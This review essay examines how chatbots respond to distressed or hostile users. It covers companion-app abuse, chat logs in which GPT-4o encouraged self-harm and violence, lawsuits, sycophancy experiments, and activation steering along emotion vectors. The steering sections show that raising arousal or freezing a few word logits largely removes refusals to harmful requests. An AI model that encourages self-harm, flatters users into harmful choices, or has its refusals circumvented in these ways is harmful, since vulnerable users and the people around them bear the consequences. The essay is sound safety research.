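Disregard was twice as common as verbal abuse, and it often contains no negative words. In one case, a parent wrote that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. The counts are probably somewhat too high. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and 29.3% of all excerpts were classed as harmful, compared with 22.7% of the 2,000 that two researchers coded by hand.

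A penalty on negative words looks more promising against insults like "You're a failure", which depend on an unpleasant word. But the negative-emotion penalty is nearly inactive when the user's first message is neutral, so a developer who wants to prevent unprompted insults would have to keep it active regardless of the user's mood.

The screenshots that Chu and colleagues collected also contain harassment that echoing can't explain. They recorded when users and chatbots first crossed a high threshold on an automatic harassment score. In the first turn of the screenshots, 827 users and 679 chatbots crossed it, which fits their conclusion that users overwhelmingly start the harassment. Over the first four turns, the totals were 1,947 users and 2,339 chatbots, so in at least 392 dialogues only the chatbot crossed the threshold in those turns. Some of these users may have provoked the chatbot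 before the screenshot began, and some of the harassment may have been part of a role-play.

Unprompted abuse can also include sexual advances. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines 800 user reviews that describe such advances by Replika. These can consist mostly of affectionate words, which a penalty on negative words would leave alone or even favour.

Researchers can't easily count any of this with automatic tools. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used lists of words and phrases to search 1.5 million user messages from 2023 for hostility towards chatbots. Only 30% of the matches for insults, 11.5% of those for profanity and 1.3% of those for hatred of particular groups were genuine. Many of the others came from quotations, fiction, code or translation requests. Of the messages that OpenAI's moderation scores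 flagged as harassment or hate but the word lists missed, only 8% were hostile to the chatbot. These exact rates may not apply to chatbots' replies, since the study covered users' messages, but a count of hurtful replies based on words alone would probably be badly inflated.

Language models do better as judges, but they aren't reliable. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested 20 of them on 2,123 labelled Replika conversations, and the best chose the right category about 85% of the time. The models were good at detecting explicit harm and worse at subtler kinds such as manipulation, and they often flagged harmless conversations. Ren and colleagues define a conversation as unsafe if the chatbot starts a harmful topic or follows the user into one. That covers both unprompted abuse and echoing, but their labels record only the type of harm, so the collection can't be used to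 compare the two.

### Suicidal and violent thoughts in long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The histories contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas screenshots show a few turns at most. A language model labelled the messages. Two researchers then checked every user message it had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent.

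After a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings within the next few messages in 66% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%, or roughly seven cases. After a violent message, it encouraged the user in a third of cases. (In one place the paper gives 17% instead, which looks like a slip, because 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

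These rates are alarming, but they describe people whom chatbots had already harmed, so they can't be applied to users in general. The labels for the chatbots' replies are also less certain than those for the users' messages, because researchers checked only a sample of them. Still, the logs are strong evidence that echoing happens in real crises, and in models far more capable than DialoGPT.

In one conversation, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back. If he still wanted to "burn them" after that, it told him to "do it with her beside you". A penalty on negative words might discourage "burn", but most of the encouragement is in phrases like "do it" and "beside you".

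A good reply to a suicidal user may need very negative words. Moore and colleagues, whose team included a psychiatrist, point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients if it is done sensitively. A penalty on negative emotion would strongly discourage a chatbot from using the word "suicide", even to ask "Are you thinking about suicide?", but would have little effect on the reply "Goodbye".

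### How common the problem is in ordinary use

The best evidence on frequency comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study that didn't depend on users choosing what to share. The researchers used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rates were higher when users discussed relationships and other personal matters.

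This isn't a rate of echoing, because Sharma and colleagues did not count insults or agreement with self-blame. But some of the patterns they describe are close to echoing. Claude sometimes confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution, and it labelled people in their lives "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive".

Some of the harm in these cases comes from negative words, and a penalty would strongly discourage "toxic". But the chatbot could still tell the user, in milder terms, to leave their partner, and the penalty could also discourage "abusive", which is the right word for a partner who beats someone.

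Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion more positively than usual. Preference training on ratings like these may strengthen a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's hostility. The preference training in *DecoupledESC* avoided this particular risk because it didn't rely on users' ratings.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its experiment, chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online and tried to get them to reflect on their behaviour. Users trolled or were hostile to the chatbot in about 21% of the conversations, and it typically stayed calm. This suggests that chatbots can avoid retaliating, at least when they have a clear purpose that conflicts with it. However, these users were hostile rather than distressed, and staying calm when insulted is different from disagreeing with someone who hates themselves.

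Some evidence also suggests that chatbots repeat users' words more than people repeat each other's. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations with two older versions of ChatGPT. The measure is the share of replies that contain a word when the previous message did, minus the share of all replies that contain it. For common nouns in English, the average was 0.442 for ChatGPT's replies to users and 0.141 for users' replies to ChatGPT. Between people, it ranged from 0.103 to 0.132.

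Part of this difference is harmless, since an answer to a question about dogs usually has to mention dogs. Blevins also didn't measure emotion words. The result makes it more plausible that a chatbot would repeat a user's phrase, such as "ruin everything", but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would agree with the phrase or question it.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several families and American states have sued chatbot companies over replies to vulnerable users. The complaints quote conversations that researchers would rarely see, but they give only one side's account, and the lawyers select the worst passages. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website.

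Kentucky's attorney general alleges that chatbots on Character.AI encouraged users to starve and harm themselves, and that one called a user a "whale". Oberoi (2026) reported the allegations in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* after a less redacted version of the court file became public. The conversations date from 2025, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company had added safety measures. The report doesn't establish whether the user had first used such language about themselves, so the chatbot may have been echoing the user or abusing them unprompted. "Whale" is an insult only in context, so a word list that scores it as an animal would miss the insult.

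*You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes another lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later took her own life, and told her "You are not delusional... you are prophetic". The reply sounds supportive, and if the quotation is accurate, its only unpleasant word is "delusional", which the chatbot used to deny that anything was wrong. A penalty on unpleasant words would discourage that word but leave the claim that she was prophetic.

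## Tests that change only the user's mood

An experiment can show whether a user's distress causes bad replies if it keeps the request the same and varies only the emotional tone. Recorded conversations can't, because upset users also tend to ask about different things. The best of these experiments suggests that distress makes most current models more agreeable. Hardly any of the experiments test whether distress makes the models hurtful.

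### The same plan with and without distress

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*. They had six commercial models advise invented users who were sure about a rash decision. One wanted to quit a job to write full time, another to quit and borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop, and the third to move abroad without a job or visa plan. The would-be writer had about 500 followers, earned $75 a month from essays and had enough savings to last six months.

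Each user appeared in three versions. The "cold" user gave all the facts in one message and asked for approval straight away. The neutral user spread the same facts over several messages without expressing emotion. The distressed user did the same but also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation, with remarks such as "I can only breathe when I write". All of them then asked "Good choice, right?" and, after the model had answered, told it to just say that things would be fine.

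"Cold" refers to a short conversation, not to an unfriendly user. Comparing cold with neutral shows the effect of a longer conversation, and comparing neutral with distressed shows the effect of emotion. Six repetitions of each combination gave 324 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the six models, scored the last two replies in each conversation without knowing which version it was judging. It gave 0 to 4 points on eight items. Four of them measure endorsement (encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone), and their sum is $E$. The other four measure caution (warning of risks, warning about money, pointing out weak grounds and advising care), and their sum is $B$. The final score is

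$$S = 100 \times \frac{E + (16 - B)}{32}$$

A reply with only warnings scores 0, one with only encouragement scores 100, and an even balance scores 50. The average was 12.2 for cold users, 18.6 for neutral users and 31.5 for distressed users. The increase from cold to neutral could be due to chance (p = 0.083). The 12.9-point increase from neutral to distressed almost certainly isn't, though its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 19.7.

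| Model | Neutral user | Distressed user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The two Google models account for more than half of the average increase. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash encouraged distressed users more than it warned them. The effect was large in two of the three flagship models, so a higher price didn't protect users. The third, Claude Opus 4.8, showed a small decrease that may be due to chance. In one reply it declined to say yes and asked whether the user wanted to go abroad or to escape from home. It also suggested that the user was so exhausted that they wanted someone else to confirm the plan.

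Since Gemini 2.5 Flash was partly judging itself, Shin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score everything again. The average increase was 13.9 points, and Opus still showed no clear change. Two of the researchers also scored a sample of 72. Their ranking agreed fairly well with Gemini's, but their scores were about 24 points higher, so the comparison between moods is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. By the researchers' scores, distressed users may have received more encouragement than warning on average.

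The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because a supportive tone alone can add up to 12.5 points. A model that gave a distressed user the same advice more gently would score as more approving. Tone can't explain the whole increase for the four models at the top of the table, but it may explain a good part of the average increase. The paper doesn't give separate results for the eight items, which would have settled this.

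Burnout is also a real reason to leave a job. A user who says they can't hold on much longer has a better case for change than one who is bored, so some shift in the advice may be right. It's hard to see how burnout could justify a business loan, though. I would put more weight on a test with many more decisions, because repeating three scenarios doesn't show how models handle others.

### Questions with a correct answer

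Emotion matters much less when the user has no stake in a particular answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before standard test questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social situations. Each sentence, such as "I feel like crying over this mess," expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise.

Accuracy barely changed. On school mathematics, where four models started at 94% to 95%, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 percentage points to a gain of 0.5. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy more, by up to 7.8 points. On medical questions, "I am extremely sad" had little more effect than "I am sad", and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by a model. Results varied most on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently raised or lowered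 accuracy.

This doesn't contradict the results on rash decisions, because a sad remark before a multiple-choice question gives the model nothing to agree with, whereas users in the other experiment pleaded with the model to say yes. Zhao and colleagues say that longer, open-ended conversations might show larger effects.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the journal version of the warmth study, reports the effects of different user moods separately. Of the emotions tested, only sadness significantly widened the gap in error rates between the models trained for warmth and the originals, from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points.

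The 11.9 points measure the difference between two models, not the effect of sadness on either one. When users stated a false belief, adding an emotion raised that difference only from 11 to 12.1 points. Most of the extra agreement with false beliefs therefore appears even when users express no emotion.

Developers can cause a similar problem without training a model. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the models to be warm, accuracy often fell, though less consistently. When the question contained a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. They also found early signs that the warm models affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice, which is closer to the situation of someone in distress.

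The wrong answers can sound kind. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". That answer could lead to someone's death, and a penalty on negative words would not apply to it.

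### False claims about someone's feelings

A chatbot can also agree with a wrong description of how someone feels. In *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*, Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) gave three models conversations between a person seeking help and a supporter, then asked about an exaggerated or weakened version of the person's emotion. For instance, "aimless and unfulfilled" became "existentially void, directionless, and engulfed in chronic emptiness" when exaggerated and "uncertain about direction at times" when weakened.

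The question came in three forms. The first asked whether the person felt that way, the second said they seemed to, and the third said they clearly did. All three models disagreed less often as the wording became more confident. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best at rejecting exaggerations, but all the models did poorly with the weakened versions.

The results for exaggerations are more useful than those for weakened claims. A model that accepts "existentially void" as a description of someone who feels aimless may deepen their gloom, and a penalty might help because the harmful agreement involves very negative words. The weakened claims are barely false, since an aimless person is also uncertain about direction, so agreeing with them may not be an error. The models are also old, and the questions were about a third person's feelings, not the user's.

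### Angry and insecure users

If current models tended to retaliate, they should do so when users are angry. The evidence on this is limited. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added expressions of anger, insecurity, joy or encouragement to 8,000 text snippets from a test for toxic language. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell slightly with every emotion. With model-written expressions of anger it fell from 0.2915 to 0.2860, and with insecurity from 0.2913 to 0.2877.

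These differences are tiny, and the paper has no significance tests. One model, GPT-4o mini, wrote most of the emotional additions, took the test and did the scoring. According to the description of the method, it rated the toxicity of each prompt, so the scores may not concern the replies at all. The experiment found no sign that anger provokes abuse, but it could easily have missed such an effect.

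Patel and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, with and without an emotional addition to the user's message, then had it choose the more positive of the two replies. When the addition was a model-written expression of insecurity, it chose the reply to the emotional message only 22% to 27% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They treat positive feedback as sycophantic, so by their measure insecurity reduced sycophancy.

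For an insecure user, though, less praise may be the sycophantic answer. Telling someone who doubts their own poem that it's weak confirms their doubt, which would be a mild form of echoing. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because nobody checked which feedback was deserved.

*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) reports an experiment in which people supplied the emotion themselves. American supervisors used GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill. They asked for improvements twice, in a neutral tone or with praise, anger or blame. Raters who didn't know the tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5.

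| User's tone | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| neutral | 2.84 |
| praise | 3.70 |
| anger | 3.53 |
| blame | 3.32 |

Praise and anger both led to clearly larger improvements than a neutral tone, while the result for blame could be due to chance. The participants wrote their own messages, so the angry ones may also have contained more useful criticism, which makes this a weaker test of emotion alone than one with fixed wording. Still, the chatbot showed no general tendency to do worse work for angry users.

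The same users then asked whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might destroy 200 jobs. GPT-4o put less emphasis on the public interest when users were angry (2.65, compared with 3.36 for a neutral tone) and less on the company's interests when they blamed it (1.08, compared with 1.78). Both differences are uncertain, because the overall tests across the four tones narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The paper's abstract and results section also describe them differently.

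Finally, the participants answered an email from an employee who had forgotten a required testing step in a product launch. Those who had blamed the chatbot wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, with average ratings of 2.08 and 1.21. There was no clear difference from the neutral group, so blame may have made people harsher, or praise may have made them kinder. Either way, the effect came from the users' own words. Bernays and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot's hostile language carries over in the same way, and they did not rate GPT-4o's replies for hostility.

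### What developers count as a failure

Developers test their models on much more serious distress, but they usually don't include a calm user making the same request for comparison. Their results therefore measure how well a model handles a crisis but don't isolate the effect of the user's mood on its replies. The table gives rates of acceptable replies reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, for GPT-5 and published by Anthropic for Claude.

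| Subject of the test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| psychosis and mania | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 92% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| suicide and self-harm | 77% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 91% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| emotional dependence on the chatbot | 50% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 97% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| suicide and self-harm, long conversations | 56% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 86% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

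The companies use different tests, so the rows don't show which company's model is safer. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes such tests as close to a worst case, often with very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

In the GPT-5 tests, a reply fails if another language model judges that it breaks OpenAI's policies. The test for emotional dependence applies the policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, so an affectionate reply can fail even if it contains no harsh words. Anthropic says Claude improved partly because newer models acknowledge a user's beliefs without reinforcing them, which suggests that excessive agreement was a large part of the problem.

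Results in newer reports are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations about self-harm, where the danger becomes clear only over several messages. A model fails if it misses the signs and helps the user towards harm. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changing the instructions in its app largely fixed this. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for placing this decline under a reassuring headline. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported roughly unchanged results in longer safety tests.

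The largest independent test had more favourable results. Transluce, an AI research organisation, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but still sometimes had trouble with stories and role-play about suicide. This weakness is more like the way chatbots played along with users in recorded companion chats than like abuse.

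Tests are also starting to cover less extreme distress. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents realistic conversations developed with more than 80 mental health experts, and notes that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists this test along with others in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. Everyday stress and relationship trouble are closer than emergencies to what Wang and colleagues wanted their chatbot to handle.

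### Agreement or hostility

Excessive agreement looks like a more common failure than hostility in current general-purpose models. It appears in five of the six models that advised on rash decisions, and warmth training makes it worse. But most of these tests can't detect hostility, so the comparison is lopsided. If a model had told the would-be writer "This is a pathetic plan and you'll go broke", it would have scored close to 0 for endorsement, about the same as a careful and kind warning. An insulting answer would likewise pass a test of factual accuracy if its facts were correct.

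If agreement is the main problem, the negative-emotion penalty is likely to make it worse. A useful warning about a loan needs words like "debt", "risk" and "fail", while "Good choice, it'll be fine" uses only neutral and pleasant words. The penalty also depends on the mood of the user's first message, so it would barely affect replies to neutral users and would mainly affect replies to distressed users, who were already getting more approving replies overall. By the chatbot's fourth reply, when these users asked for approval, the guidance term would also be pushing it away from their opening mood.

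If hostility turns out to be common after all, a penalty on words like "pathetic" has a clearer purpose, but it would still need to leave warnings alone. A developer could check this by testing the three rash decisions on the same model with and without the penalty, and counting insults and warnings separately. A drop in insults would count in the penalty's favour only if the warnings stayed.

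## Changing a model's emotional tone from the inside

Researchers can make a chatbot warmer or colder without further training by changing its internal activity while it writes. This technique, called steering, is useful for studying side effects because the user's message and the model's parameters stay the same. It offers the most direct evidence on whether a warmer model has to agree with users more, and whether a model that agrees less has to be harsh.

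### Finding an emotion and adding it

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to concepts such as sadness.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how researchers found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who experience each emotion, fed the stories back in and recorded the activity. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B with 1,200 stories per emotion. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average activity for stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all 171 emotions,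 the emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \bar{x}$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns have little to do with emotion.

To steer the model, they add the vector to its activity $x$ at each word:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e\rVert}$$

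The strength $\alpha$ is a fraction of the activity's own length, and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When Anthropic changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose towards a lethal level. When a user wrote "Everything is just terrible right now", the "loving" vector became active before and during Claude's reply. This doesn't look like mirroring, since the user had expressed misery. It's only one example, though, and *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't separate an emotion from the situations that usually go with it, so the "loving" vector might partly represent a situation in which someone needs comfort.

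### The trade-off between sycophancy and harshness

*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises Anthropic's experiments in steering Claude along such vectors. The "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors were linked to sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotion made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Steering could therefore leave a distressed user with a chatbot that either approves of a terrible plan or responds to it coldly.

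The post's own experiments measured this in two open models, using 100 prompts containing delusions, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and similar claims. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed the claim and whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh (cold, dismissive or condescending). The positive direction was the average of the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "proud". The people-pleasing direction was the average of those for seeking approval, seeking validation and pleasing others.

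| | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies without steering | about 20% | about 17% |
| Range of strengths in the main test | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Adding positive emotion | warmer, more sycophantic | warmer, more sycophantic |
| Adding people-pleasing | up to about 80% sycophantic | up to about 62% sycophantic |
| Subtracting positive emotion | less sycophantic, harsher at high strengths | no harsh replies |

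Adding positive emotion had the same effect in both models, but only Qwen became harsher when it was subtracted. Gemma may still have the trade-off. Its test covered a narrower range because its text became unstable outside it, and that range didn't include the strongly negative settings where Qwen's harshness mainly appeared.

The post then asks whether positive emotion raises sycophancy only because it overlaps with people-pleasing. To find out, it removes the overlap. If $c$ is the people-pleasing direction and $p$ the positive one, scaled to length 1, the remainder is

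$$c' = c - (c \cdot p)\,p$$

Steering along this remainder no longer raised sycophancy, while positive emotion still raised it after the same treatment. So approval-seeking doesn't seem to be the cause. The replies also stayed warm, and the post suggests that the remainder could make a model less sycophantic without making it harsh. But the evidence that it reduced sycophancy in Qwen is weak, because the rate fell by two replies in 100, to about 18%.

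None of these prompts came from someone in despair, and a reply can be harsh because it is cold, even if it contains no insults or hurtful words. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) shows this with an experiment that used one neuron to control the warmth of a character played by a model. Three raters judged that the tone moved as planned in 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. With the neuron set to cool throughout, the character ended one dialogue with "Don't get your hopes up, I might still change my mind".

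### Why emotional steering changes refusals

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a simpler structure behind the emotion vectors. They computed vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, had the model rate each emotion's valence and arousal, and fitted the two axes that best reproduced those ratings. They then steered the model along each axis separately, and repeated the refusal tests on two Qwen3 models.

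Arousal had the more consistent effect. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama refused 86.5% of the time without steering, 93.5% at an arousal setting of −0.30 and 59.5% at +0.30. At +0.45 refusals fell to 5%, but arousal steering at that strength produced abnormal text in 29% to 71% of replies, so the results at weaker settings are more informative. The larger Qwen3 model's refusal rate moved in the same direction but much less, from 95.5% to 67.0% across its whole range of settings.

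More arousal also made Llama more sycophantic, which here means choosing the same answer as the user on multiple-choice questions of opinion. On political questions, the model agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with lower arousal and 84% with higher arousal. Valence had mixed effects. Lower valence cut agreement on the political questions to 47%, but on questions about language research, agreement fell from 97% to 91% with lower valence and to 85% with higher valence. These valence results fit poorly with the simple link between positive emotion and sycophancy in the other experiments, perhaps partly because multiple-choice answers leave no room for a supportive tone.

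Sun and colleagues propose that steering works largely through particular words. A model's last step compares its internal activity with an output vector $u_i$ for each word $i$, and the result is that word's logit. Leaving aside some rescaling, adding an amount $s$ of a direction $v$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta h_i = s\,(u_i \cdot v)$$

Every word whose output vector points along $v$ becomes more likely. Refusal words such as "can't" and "sorry" are lower in valence and arousal than compliance words such as "sure" and "Here", so raising arousal would favour compliance even if nothing else in the model changed. The opening words matter a great deal, because "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies.

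Sun and colleagues tested this by freezing the logits of 21 typical words at their values for the first word of the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the typical words, but weaker evidence about steering. With arousal slightly lowered, the model refused 90.0% of the time without freezing and 44.0% with the typical words frozen, so steering still raised the frozen rate by 18 points. Sun and colleagues say that the steering effect collapses, which doesn't fit these numbers. One possible explanation is that the frozen values already included the effect of steering on the first word.

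The positions Sun and colleagues report for the two groups of words are also puzzling. On average the groups differ by 0.023 in valence and only about 0.007 in arousal, although arousal controls refusals more reliably. The paper also gives an angle between the groups that would make arousal the larger difference, so one of the figures may be wrong. Sun and colleagues don't claim that words are the only mechanism.

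### What this implies for a penalty on words

The negative-emotion penalty also changes logits according to emotional scores, but gradually, during training. If "can't", "sorry" and "no" score low and "yes" and "sure" score high, the penalty will tend to replace disagreement with approval. A user who asks "Good choice, right?" would get a "yes" more often, and one who asks for help with self-harm might be refused less often. The freezing experiment makes this more plausible because it shows that interfering with a few words can undo a refusal.

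The human scores in a word list only partly match a model's internal axes. Across 44,728 words from Mohammad's newer list, Sun and colleagues found that the scores correlated with the model's axes at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The squared correlations imply that the human scores account for about half of the variation along the valence axis and about 5% along the arousal axis. A penalty based on the list would therefore act on valence fairly predictably, but it could easily miss arousal, which had the clearest effect on refusals.

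Other work also suggests that valence is largely a matter of vocabulary. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 between human valence ratings and Gemma's fixed representations of single words, before the model uses any context. For arousal, the correlation was 0.18 at that stage and rose to 0.67 about two thirds of the way through the model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple averages of word vectors can identify the emotion of a story, even when the story may not name it. A story that avoids the word "grief" can still contain "funeral" and "tears". These findings suggest that a word list works better than its many errors imply, at least for recognising pleasant and unpleasant topics. However, averages of words can't explain the Tylenol result or the effects of steering.

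### Where the replications disagree

Several groups have used open models to repeat parts of Anthropic's study, and they agree that valence is the main difference between emotion vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models, each with stories written by both models. The table shows how closely the two main patterns in the vectors match human ratings.

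| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | up to 0.76 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | up to 0.83 | 0.21 to 0.41 |

The figures for the last two models come from each model's best layer, so they are slightly inflated compared with the others. Both models had weak arousal results with stories by Apertus and better ones with stories by Gemma. Hollowell also found that the typical arousal correlation fell to 0.43 with 27 emotions instead of 171, which explains why Sun and colleagues couldn't find arousal in any single main pattern. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, despite the close match in the table.

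Steering gives less consistent results. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) tested whether emotion vectors change which of 64 activities a model prefers. Adding positive emotion made the steered activities more attractive to Claude but less attractive to Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between expected and actual shifts was 0.85 for Claude and −0.96 for Llama. Hong attributes Llama's reversal to a sharp drop in its preference for unsafe activities when positive emotion is added. Llama's shifts were also very small. The "content" vector lowered its ratings by 4.6 points, while "blissful" raised Claude's by 212. Llama's weaker preferences explain only part of that gap, because its ratings covered a range 3.6 times narrower but its shifts were roughly 50 times smaller.

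Sun and colleagues made this same model more compliant with harmful requests by raising arousal. Whether steering Llama towards positive emotion makes it more permissive seems to depend on which emotion researchers add and what they measure. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It finds that small models represent emotions in similar ways and that differences in compliance arise later, in how the models use those representations. A steering result from Claude may therefore not apply to another chatbot, even one with very similar emotion vectors.

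Opposite emotions don't always have opposite vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, measured the angle between the vectors for pairs such as "happy" and "sad". The cosine of that angle would be −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions, but it was above 0 for every opposite pair in every model. Jeong subtracted the activity for neutral text, not the average over all emotions, so whatever emotional texts have in common probably stayed in both vectors. Hong, who used the average, found that "loving" and "hostile" push word probabilities in opposite directions. For a developer, removing hostility may not be the same as adding love.

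Jeong's steering still worked well for changing tone. An independent classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, doubling the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. But too much steering destroys some models' writing. In one version of Llama, perplexity rose from 14.9 to about 1,870 when the strength increased tenfold.

Part of any steering effect may also come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared emotion directions with 50 random ones in two small Qwen models. Their original valence direction changed the models' sentiment judgements less than the strongest random direction did. It had a larger effect only after they removed patterns common in neutral text. The random directions that Sun and colleagues tried had almost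 no effect on refusals, so their main result passes this test.

### From the user's message to the reply

Researchers can also use emotion vectors to measure mirroring without steering the model. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) studied how much of a user's emotion remains in the replies of Llama 3.2 3B. They derived vectors for ten emotions from descriptions in EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset used to train MIME, and measured how closely 200 user messages and the model's replies matched the vector for the user's emotion. The match indicates which emotion is present, but only loosely how intense it is.

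The average match fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies. The next table shows the fall for some of the emotions, with 20 messages per emotion.

| User's emotion | Fall from message to reply |
|---|---|
| furious | 0.269 |
| angry | 0.229 |
| devastated | 0.166 |
| sad | 0.085 |
| lonely | 0.077 |
| grateful | −0.070 (a rise) |

Llama's replies therefore kept much more of a user's sadness than of their anger, which is roughly what one would want from a supportive listener. Recorded companion chats show a similar pattern, with chatbots mirroring joy far more than anger. The negative-emotion penalty would work against this pattern because it discourages sad words more strongly than angry ones.

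But a drop in the match can mean either calm sympathy or bland indifference, and nobody rated the replies. The model also had instructions to act as a medical assistant and answer in one or two sentences, which may have made its replies less emotional.

### How far steering can stand in for training

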